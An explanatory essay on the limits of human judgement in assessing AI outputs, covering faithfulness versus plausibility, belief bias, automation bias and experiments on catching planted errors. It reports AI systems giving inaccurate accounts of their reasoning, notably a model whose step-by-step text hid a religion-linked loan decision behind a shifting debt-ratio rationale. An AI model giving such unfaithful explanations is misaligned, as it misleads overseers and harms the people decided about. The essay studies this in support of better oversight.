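# The limits of human judgement in deciding whether a model's outputs are justified

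## What does it mean for a model's output to be justified?

Companies, hospitals and public offices use AI models to make or recommend decisions, and someone has to judge whether those decisions are good. Often an evaluator, the person who inspects a model's output and accepts or rejects it, reads the answer and its explanation and decides whether the answer seems well supported. The explanation may be a text, a set of highlighted inputs or a list of factors. The evaluator's verdict is an intuitive judgement if it rests on how the output reads and what the evaluator already knows, rather than on a fixed test procedure. How much trust it deserves depends on what the evaluator is trying to establish, because "justified" can mean several things.

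Suppose a bank's model refuses an application for a loan of €20,000 and writes "income too low for the amount requested". The file shows a yearly income of €18,000. A loan officer reads the refusal, finds it reasonable and signs it. The officer could have been asking any of these questions:

- Is the decision right?
- Are the stated reasons true, and do they support the decision? (This is soundness.)
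- Did those reasons produce the decision? (This is faithfulness.)
- Does the system decide well across all applicants?

### How the four questions come apart

A loan refusal is right, in the sense used here, if the applicant would have failed to repay. A refusal can be wrong even when the income figure is accurate, low income does make default more likely, the model refused because of it, and the bank's other decisions are good. The applicant might have repaid because she lives with her parents and spends almost nothing. A reason such as low income makes the verdict probable but doesn't guarantee it. In mathematics, by contrast, true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false theorem, so a wrong answer means that the argument has a false premise or an invalid step.

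Now suppose the payslip shows €81,000 and the model misread it as €18,000. "Income too low" is false, so the explanation is unsound. It is still faithful, because the misreading caused the refusal. The applicant also has large debts and would have defaulted, so the bank was right to refuse. If the model rarely misreads a payslip, its overall record can also be excellent.

An unfaithful explanation can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the model refused because of the applicant's debts, which are a legitimate predictor of default, and generated the sentence about income afterwards. The income was also low enough to support a refusal by itself, so the explanation is false only about how the model reached its decision. This matters to the applicant, who may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again because of the debts.

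The refusal may also be justified even though the system is bad. If the model gives no weight to debts, it will approve loans to well-paid people who cannot repay them, and nothing in this applicant's file will show that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the overseer who corrects single outputs from the people who monitor a system's behaviour in aggregate, for instance by checking fairness between groups over many decisions.

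*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental result close to the loan example. Seven language models received pairs of synthetic loan applications, each pair differing in one attribute. In one pair, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. The step-by-step reasoning text it wrote before each answer treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one case and a tolerable one in the other. Neither text cited religion.

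A single flipped pair could be chance, since a language model does not always give the same answer twice. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses mentioned religion. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that a language model wrote the variations and may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute. Still, a lender could defend either verdict on the numbers, and a reader who saw only one response would have little reason to object. The debt ratio cannot explain why the two verdicts differ, because it was the same both times.

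### Plausibility and faithfulness

The loan officer has noticed that the explanation is convincing. This property is called plausibility, and it differs from all four things the officer might want to know. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished it from faithfulness, which they described as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and complained that many researchers confused the two.

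Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system in which one component makes a decision and another generates a text to go with it. Engineers train the text generator on explanations that people have written, so it learns to produce similar ones, but nothing in that training ties its text to how the first component reached the decision. They think it is dangerous, for example, when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because the judge acts on it with confidence.

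Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and would then not need the explanation. People can report only whether the explanation fits their own idea of a good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out scoring explanations against human-provided answers on similar grounds. Models that make bad decisions also need faithful explanations, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision will often look bad.

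A loan officer who knows nothing about the model's internals can still gather evidence about whether its explanation is faithful, by raising the income figure, leaving everything else unchanged and seeing whether the refusal becomes an approval. That evidence comes from the experiment rather than from reading the explanation, so the argument still holds for intuitive judgement.

Checking whether explanations make people better at their work doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights always misstate what drove the answer.

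Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the computation behind a decision and loses information, so a critic who looks hard enough will always find some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or range of inputs. "Income too low" might explain most of a bank's refusals fairly well but the borderline ones poorly.

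The gap between plausibility and soundness is less absolute, because a reader with the payslip can check the stated income against it. It becomes harmful when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong decision. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique from the field of explainable AI (XAI), calls such cases "misleading explanations" and argues that choosing explanation methods for their plausibility makes them more frequent. It cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most popular of twelve criteria. Many of these evaluations need no live reader, since a program can measure the overlap between the features an explanation highlights and those that people marked beforehand. The resulting score still depends on a human idea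 of a good reason, even though it looks objective.

The distinction matters more for language models because they write their own explanations. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that these explanations are persuasive partly because the models are trained on a huge range of human writing and partly because they are trained on human feedback. They add that neither kind of training guarantees that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

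### Where human reading serves as the test

Developers collect people's judgements of model answers and use them in training, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as common practice for current language models. Benchmark builders use human graders for essays, long answers and other open-ended work that has no single correct answer. Auditors review past decisions, as a senior radiologist might review diagnoses from an AI-assisted clinic. The law also requires meaningful human involvement in some decisions about people.

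That legal duty is only partly in force. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions about a person that lack meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it with an €825 million fine against Uber. The European Commission wants to amend the GDPR, but *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as proposals on 17 November 2026. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights group EDRi, a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the plan to weaken Article 22.

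The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the human must be able to do. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output correctly and override it. This duty does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A private bank's credit model that is already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Elsewhere, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

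### Scoring the evaluator

To find out how good an evaluator is, a researcher needs ground truth, the right verdict as established independently of that evaluator. Experimenters can get it by planting errors. In real lending, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the researcher uses a substitute such as the bank's written policy or a panel of experts. Sometimes the substitute is itself based on human reading. Arcuschin and colleagues needed a standard for whether a model's text cited an attribute as a reason, so two of them labelled 100 samples by hand. Their agreement was substantial but not perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.737, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that assessing fairness adds a further difficulty, because the researcher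 must first choose a standard of fairness.

Each ground truth also applies to only one question. An evaluator whose judgements match repayment records is good at spotting wrong loan decisions, but may be very bad at spotting unfaithful explanations.

Once the researcher has fixed the ground truth, each verdict has one of four outcomes:

| | The output has no flaw | The output has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
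| The evaluator accepts it | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| The evaluator flags a flaw | False alarm | Catch |

Some papers call a miss a "false positive", because they count acceptance as the positive verdict. The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of flawless outputs that the evaluator flags. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, blends the two according to how common flaws are. If *p* is the proportion of outputs with a flaw, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

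accuracy = 1 − *p* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

When flaws are rare, *p* is small and the miss rate has little effect on accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan decisions are flawed, and an officer catches 10 of them, misses 40 and raises 10 false alarms. The officer's accuracy is 95%, even though the miss rate is 80%. A colleague who approves all 1,000 decisions without reading them is also 95% accurate. If a better model made only 10 flawed decisions, the colleague's accuracy would rise to 99%.

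A milder version of this appears in Arcuschin and colleagues' test of their own bias-detecting program. They planted biases in a model in 80 test cases, half with the bias hidden from the reasoning text and half with it stated openly. The program classified 92.5% of the cases correctly, and all six errors were hidden biases it failed to detect, or 15% of the hidden biases.

A high miss rate can mean that an evaluator cannot see the flaws, or that the evaluator half sees them and lets them pass. Langer and colleagues propose to separate these with signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell flawed outputs from flawless ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given some apparent evidence of one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

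*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The officer who caught 10 flaws out of 50 has a *d′* of about 1.5. Another officer with exactly the same *d′*, but more willing to object, would catch 40 of the 50 and raise about 250 false alarms. Her accuracy would be only 74%. If a missed flaw costs the bank more than about eight false alarms do, she is nevertheless the better reviewer.

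Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes reviewers more likely to miss faulty outputs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names this bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further, stating that if a person accepts an output as valid mainly because an automated system made it, the process is in effect automated. If a loan officer signs refusals on that basis, the bank ends up with the same decisions the model would have made alone.

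## How do people decide that an output looks justified?

An evaluator who can't test an output has to judge it by cues, which are features that usually accompany a good answer. Experts can learn which cues to trust if they find out often enough whether their judgements were right. But a flawed output can still agree with the evaluator's opinion, read smoothly, be several pages long, include an explanation and use all the expected terms. Researchers have measured the effect of some of these cues in controlled experiments, but the evidence for others is much more limited.

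### Agreement with the conclusion

The classic experiments on this cue are decades older than language models. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students to judge syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises are meant to establish a conclusion. Slightly reworded, one of them went like this:

- Nothing addictive is cheap.
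- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but the premises do not establish it. If expensive cigarettes were addictive, and cheap cigarettes and everything else were not, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false. The premises do establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

The students had instructions to treat the premises as true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Each experiment combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. These are the shares of participants who accepted each kind:

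| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. Evans and colleagues tried to eliminate it. Their first experiment had embedded the premises in a prose passage of about 80 words, so in the second they gave one group only the premises. In the third, they told participants twice to say yes if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage. The bias persisted despite both changes. Logic also affected participants' judgements, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in all three experiments.

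Belief impaired judgement most when the argument was invalid. In the first experiment, participants accepted 92% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and only 8% when it was not. One possible reason is that people accept conclusions they find believable and examine the argument only when they don't. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a later meta-analysis, calls this account selective scrutiny and lists several alternatives. People may instead misunderstand what "follows" means, and accept any believable conclusion that the premises allow but do not prove. Evans and colleagues also raise the possibility that their unbelievable conclusions were not unbelievable enough. Raters had placed them only about one point below the middle of a seven-point scale, while the believable ones were near the top.

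The first two accounts describe different ways an evaluator can fail. Under selective scrutiny, a loan officer who agrees with the decision to refuse a loan barely reads the reasons for it. Under the other account, she reads the reasons but checks only whether they are compatible with refusing the loan.

People's judgement may also depend on what they look at first. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that, among participants who thought aloud, belief mainly influenced those who started from the conclusion, while those who started from the premises reasoned better. Many language models give the answer before the explanation, which could make readers more likely to judge the output by their beliefs. This is an extrapolation, because the association does not show that reading order caused the difference.

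People can misjudge even a short, simple argument. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* reports a test using this one: all flowers fade, all roses fade, so all roses are flowers. Only 4% of untrained participants correctly answered that the conclusion does not follow.

It can still be rational to consult one's beliefs. If an experienced loan officer would have refused the application herself, that is some evidence that the refusal is right, but not that the stated reasons support it, which is the kind of question Evans and colleagues were asking. If her belief is wrong, relying on it also misleads her about the decision itself.

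When many people share a wrong belief, they may agree with a model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately used questions fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the model gave only an answer, with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions, so it does not show that people generally prefer wrong answers. But on questions that people often get wrong, where evaluators most need help, their agreement with an answer is a poor sign that it is right.

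### Fluency, length and familiar words

Much of the evidence that smooth writing hides errors is observational. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The evaluators were academics who research communication technologies, and all three belonged to the six-person team that ran the study.

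The evaluation had three rounds. In the first, the evaluators scored answers to ten questions from 1 to 5 on criteria that included correctness, relevance and bias. Many of the questions were about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics. The second round used seven everyday problems and also asked the evaluators about clarity and satisfaction. For the third, the team wrote six questions designed to mislead by referring to things that do not exist. The evaluators answered yes or no to whether there were errors and added a comment.

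The evaluators overlooked many flaws. One question concerned a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini's answer correctly stated this and then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. LeChat planned a mid-May trip to Japan around three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would usually be over by then. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced material, and they often treated unrequested extras as a bonus.

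Oliveira and colleagues think that fluency and good organisation encourage readers to repair the flaws in an answer. A reader fills in a missing step, takes speculation for reasonable elaboration, or finds a way for two conflicting statements to both be true, and so approves an argument that is partly her own. With the Japanese itinerary, for example, a charitable reader could assume that the traveller's dates were flexible.

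This is a believable account of what happened, but the study cannot establish it. The researchers inferred the repairs from scores and comments, and nobody rated a clumsy version of the same answers. To show that fluency was responsible, an experimenter would have to keep the content fixed and change only the prose. (The effect of a confident tone has been easier to measure.)

The evaluators also struggled to keep the criteria separate. For example, they confused correctness with depth, and some of their scores contradicted their comments. The three evaluators gave the same answer about a travel schedule the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that an overall feeling about the answer determined many of the scores. If so, separate scores for correctness, relevance and bias may all record the same impression.

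Length and references helped make answers look justified. The evaluators tended to give credit for many references without consistently checking whether the sources were real or relevant, and one called a clear and complete answer too brief. When the team asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini produced 1,551 words and LeChat 386. The analysts found that the extra length did not make the answer proportionately better.

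In a small experiment, people missed fewer errors in medium-length answers than in short or long ones, which suggests that longer answers are not simply more persuasive. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5. The researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning in seven of the answers, so participants could catch the error by noticing that the two did not match. Participants missed an estimated 75% of the errors in short answers, 46% in medium ones and 69% in long ones. They accepted correct answers 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length.

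A short answer may give the reader too little to check, and a long one too much to hold in mind. But each question had only one answer, and the seven flawed answers were divided among three length bands, so the errors in the medium ones may just have been easier to spot. The longest answer had only 150 words, a tenth as many as Gemini wrote about buses. The experiment gives some reason to doubt a simple rule about length, but it is too small to establish a better rule.

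Of these cues, familiar keywords have the weakest support. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators often skimmed for prominent terms, such as a country's name or an institution's acronym, and took them as a sign that the answer was about the right thing. A reader who skims this way could easily miss some of the chatbots' errors. LeChat answered a question about bus refunds with rules for flights, and DeepSeek, asked about a reform of Portugal's health service, mixed in options from Spain and Australia. The study did not measure how often skimming caused an evaluator to miss an error.

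### The presence of an explanation

People trust a recommendation more when an explanation comes with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), online workers looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. Workers who saw only the recommendation rated their trust at 3.17 on a five-point scale, and those who also saw an explanation rated it at 3.56. The second group also made better decisions, with 74% correct against 68%, so the additional trust had some basis.

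The researchers compared two kinds of explanation: a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised, and four photographs of meals that it had categorised as similar. Most workers preferred the AI that listed ingredients, trusted it more and found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they decided correctly only 48% of the time with the list, about as often as by guessing, and 63% of the time with the photographs. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that anyone could see by comparing the pictures.

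When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation led to similar results. They differed in how well they helped people catch the AI's errors, which is the reason for having an evaluator. A designer who chose the more popular kind would have picked the worse one.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient list required more thought, because workers had to know how fatty each item was. Many workers may have skipped that effort and accepted the recommendation, and the apparent difficulty of the explanation may have made the AI seem more competent. A worker's rating would then reflect the impression the explanation made, even if the worker never used it to check the recommendation.

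Two further results fit this idea. In a separate experiment, 183 workers had to predict what the AI would decide, which forced them to study the explanations. They found the ingredient lists more demanding, and this time most preferred the photographs. Eight of 11 people who did the original task while thinking aloud also preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them engage with the explanations. So the ratings did not predict how well people would catch errors, and they changed with the task. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but did not test the proposed mechanism directly.

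Explanations from language models can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An answer without an explanation can have a milder version of this effect. According to *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer made people between 5.6 and 7 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence grew by far more than that improvement justified.

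Yet a plausible explanation does not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful. For each of ten old Eurovision songs, participants read the lyrics, heard a clip and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half of the 80 participants also saw explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

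Most people never switched to the AI's answer. Seven of the 40 who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. Those who saw explanations were more doubtful that the AI could pick the next winner, but they gave it slightly higher scores on a trust questionnaire. None of them pointed out that some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, even though the AI had supposedly been given only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

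Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in switching or in how people saw the AI, but the sample was small, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The order of events may matter more than the explanations did. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's and may have become attached to it, whereas in the meal experiment they saw the recommendation from the start. Evaluators who decide for themselves first may be harder to mislead but also harder to correct, as people in the Spillner experiment mostly kept their wrong guesses too.

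### The label on the output

Evaluators also respond to who supposedly produced the output. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the student deserved 8) or too lenient (the student deserved 2). The teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark before entering their own.

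Many teachers did not arrive at the fair mark. In the harsh version, those who thought the mark they were shown came from a colleague were off by about 1.4 points on average, and those who thought it came from an algorithm by about 1.6 points. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the error was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

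The teachers left more of the algorithm's error than of the colleague's uncorrected, but only when the marking was too strict. If automation bias were a general habit of deferring to machines, this should have happened in both versions. Goulas and colleagues argue that strictness makes an algorithm look competent, and their analysis attributes most of the effect to perceived ability. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the source only after they had entered their marks, and on average they rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's. The experiment also made the right mark unusually easy to find, so it isolates the influence of the label but does not show how well teachers catch errors in ordinary marking.

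### When people stop checking

Cues influence people most when they have decided not to look further. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users checked less when the stakes were low, they were in a hurry, the task bored them or the system had done well before. One described concluding, after some good results, "I can offload this. Let it do it."

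Some of them deliberately skipped the checking, which can be sensible for unimportant work. Others noticed only afterwards that they had skipped it. One realised how little they had been checking when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Several would have appeared to be supervising an AI agent, because they kept prompting it and approving its actions, but they looked only at whether the final result seemed to work.

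In interviews, people can report only the lapses they noticed and remember. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore watched 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, but they missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 79% of those misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

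In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but the extra work was often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, nearly twice as long as those who missed it.

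A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is very uncertain, but the drop is consistent with the interviews, in which people described a good result as a reason to stop looking.

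## Which errors do readers catch, and which do they miss?

A written justification can contain contradictions, fabricated details and omissions. Suppose a bank's explanation for refusing a loan says the applicant has no debts but later cites her heavy repayments. A loan officer could notice this contradiction from the text alone. If the explanation mentioned a bankruptcy that appears nowhere in the applicant's file, or left out her mother's offer to guarantee the loan, the officer would have to compare the text with the file to notice. To catch the omission, the officer would also have to decide that the explanation needed to mention the offer.

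### An experiment with planted errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice each kind of error. They took 400 moral scenarios from a benchmark, each with a picture, a short description and a label marking the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images, wrote step-by-step explanations about them. Half of the explanations ended in the labelled verdict and half in the opposite one.

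The researchers left some texts clean and planted one error in each of the others. To make an omission, they deleted a sentence on which the verdict depended and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence to negate its main claim. For a fabrication, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. Two annotators checked 120 of the altered texts and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

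Each of 800 American crowd workers then read one text alongside its picture and description. They first answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

Readers flagged 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with a fabricated detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also wrongly flagged 15.5% of the clean texts. The difference between contradictions and fabrications is too small to mean much, but omissions were clearly harder to notice.

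Some of these catches were probably luck, since readers could answer yes without having noticed the planted error. If readers who overlooked the error still answered yes 15.5% of the time, as readers of the clean texts did, then about 63% of readers noticed the contradictions, 60% the fabricated details and only 28% the omissions.

### What a clean reading is worth

The sensitivity index *d′* from the first section also takes false alarms into account. For contradictions,

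*d′* = *z*(0.690) − *z*(0.155) = 0.50 − (−1.02) ≈ 1.5

The same calculation gives a *d′* of about 1.4 for fabricated details and 0.75 for omissions. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with a *d′* of 1.5 who saw a contradictory text next to a clean one would pick out the flawed one 86% of the time. The figure would be 70% for an omission and 50% for guessing. Because each worker judged only one text, these values describe the group and not any individual.

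A bank or hospital will usually want to know how likely a text is to be flawed when a reader has found nothing wrong with it. That depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts contain an omission and the other 900 are clean. At the workers' rates, readers would pass about 61 of the flawed texts and 761 of the clean ones. About 7.4% of the unflagged texts would then contain an omission, compared with 10% of all the texts.

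In general, with *p*, *m* and *f* as in the earlier formula for accuracy,

chance that an unflagged text is flawed = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

For contradictions, with *p* still at 10%, the result is 3.9%.

| Planted error | Texts flagged | *d′* | Chance that an unflagged text has the error, if 10% of texts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.9% |
| Fabricated detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 4.2% |
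| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 7.4% |

Adding readers would be an inefficient way to reduce the risk from omissions. Even if readers judged independently, eight of them would have to find nothing wrong before the chance of an omission fell below 1%, compared with three for contradictions. At least one of those eight would also raise a false alarm on about three-quarters of the clean texts. And real readers are not independent, because a gap that one person misses will probably escape the next person too.

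### Agreement with the verdict

The workers objected much more often when the model reached the wrong verdict, meaning the one that conflicted with the benchmark's label:

| Share of texts flagged | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Fabricated detail | 51% | 78% |

Belief-bias experiments with syllogisms also showed that people find less fault with an argument if they accept its conclusion. Park and colleagues assigned the verdicts at random, so the verdict caused the difference in their study, not which people happened to agree.

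If anything, seeing a wrong verdict made workers worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. They were more likely to object to any text, including clean ones. Their *d′* was about 0.6 for omissions and 1.5 for contradictions, against 1.3 and 1.9 for workers who saw a right verdict.

I would not put much weight on the exact values. The false-alarm rate of 4% represents about four people, if the groups were of equal size. The ground truth is also debatable, because an argument for a wrong moral verdict presumably has a weak premise somewhere, even if it contains none of the three planted errors. Some of the 27% who flagged a clean text may therefore have had a fair objection. If so, the overall false-alarm rate of 15.5% is too high, and the workers were somewhat better readers than the calculations above suggest.

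Workers who gave higher agreement ratings also tended to trust the system more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two ratings. Workers who flagged a flawed text rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed the error trusted the system about as much as workers who read clean texts, with averages of 3.12 and 3.23.

Omissions were the most likely to go unnoticed while the reader remained favourable. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, the worker missed it and still rated agreement or trust at 5 or more. For contradictions the figure was 14.5% and for fabricated details 13.0%. (A breakdown by verdict in the same paper gives 35% and 42% for omissions, which is hard to reconcile with 27.5%, but the ranking puts omissions first either way.)

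These findings do not establish that trust makes people careless. The researchers did not choose who would notice an error, and people who already distrust AI may both look harder for errors and give lower ratings.

### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the texts sounded. Some used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and others used "definitely" and "it is evident that". Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had no statistically significant effect on agreement or trust, so a developer who only asked users how much they trusted the system would have missed the effect of tone on error reporting.

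Park and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect errors. However, the three percentages seem to include the clean texts, since workers flagged about 58% of the flawed ones overall. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, which would be a change in response bias rather than in sensitivity. The effect was largest for omissions, where a reader who suspects something is missing has no specific sentence to point to.

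### How common are omissions?

Omissions are harder to score than the other two errors because people often leave things out of good arguments. A missing step can invalidate a mathematical proof, but someone who explains why it is wrong to kick a dog doesn't usually add that kicking hurts. Park and colleagues accept that some workers may have found the deleted sentence too obvious to need saying. When the annotators disagreed about whether a text was clean, it was mostly over a borderline omission. Some of the workers' misses may therefore have been reasonable judgements.

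The same difficulty affects the claim that omissions are the most common error in real outputs. Park and colleagues collected reasoning texts from six models and had one of them, GPT-5.2, label the errors. Omissions were the largest category for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%. The paper describes these figures as shares of the texts, but they fit its other results better as shares of the errors, because a separate check found errors of any kind in only 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's texts. If so, roughly one text in seven would contain an omission.

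Even that figure could be too high. When the researchers tested the labelling instructions on texts known to have no errors, the AI grader wrongly flagged an error in 20% of them, nearly as often as it flagged errors in real texts. Somewhat reassuringly, two annotators agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample.

Audits of AI-written medical notes disagree about what share of errors are omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. But *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial AI scribes (programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note), found that 62.8% of 618 verified errors were additions or wrong statements, which leaves at most 37% for omissions.

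The standard of proof explains much of the difference. The auditors in *One note in three* looked hard for omissions, but they confirmed only 6.1% of the suspected cases, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If they had confirmed both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 47% of summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, left out relevant information and 42% contained fabrications. Omissions are clearly common in AI-written notes, but whether they are the most common error depends on how much the auditor thinks a note has to include.

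### Doctors checking AI drafts

The crowd workers' catch rates may not hold for professional work. The workers had no stake in the scenarios, and the researchers chose moral questions partly because they expected errors in them to be especially hard to notice. On the other hand, the workers had to state whether there was an error, a question a busy professional may never ask. A single yes-or-no answer also doesn't show what someone would find by checking the text line by line. The errors were planted, and may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

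A trial in a children's emergency department avoids several of these problems, because the errors were the model's own and the doctors were checking documents about real patients. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to conventional discharge documents or to ones that a language model had drafted and a doctor had checked. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

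The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support (82%), but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few errors, but the gap between them is too wide to attribute to chance alone.

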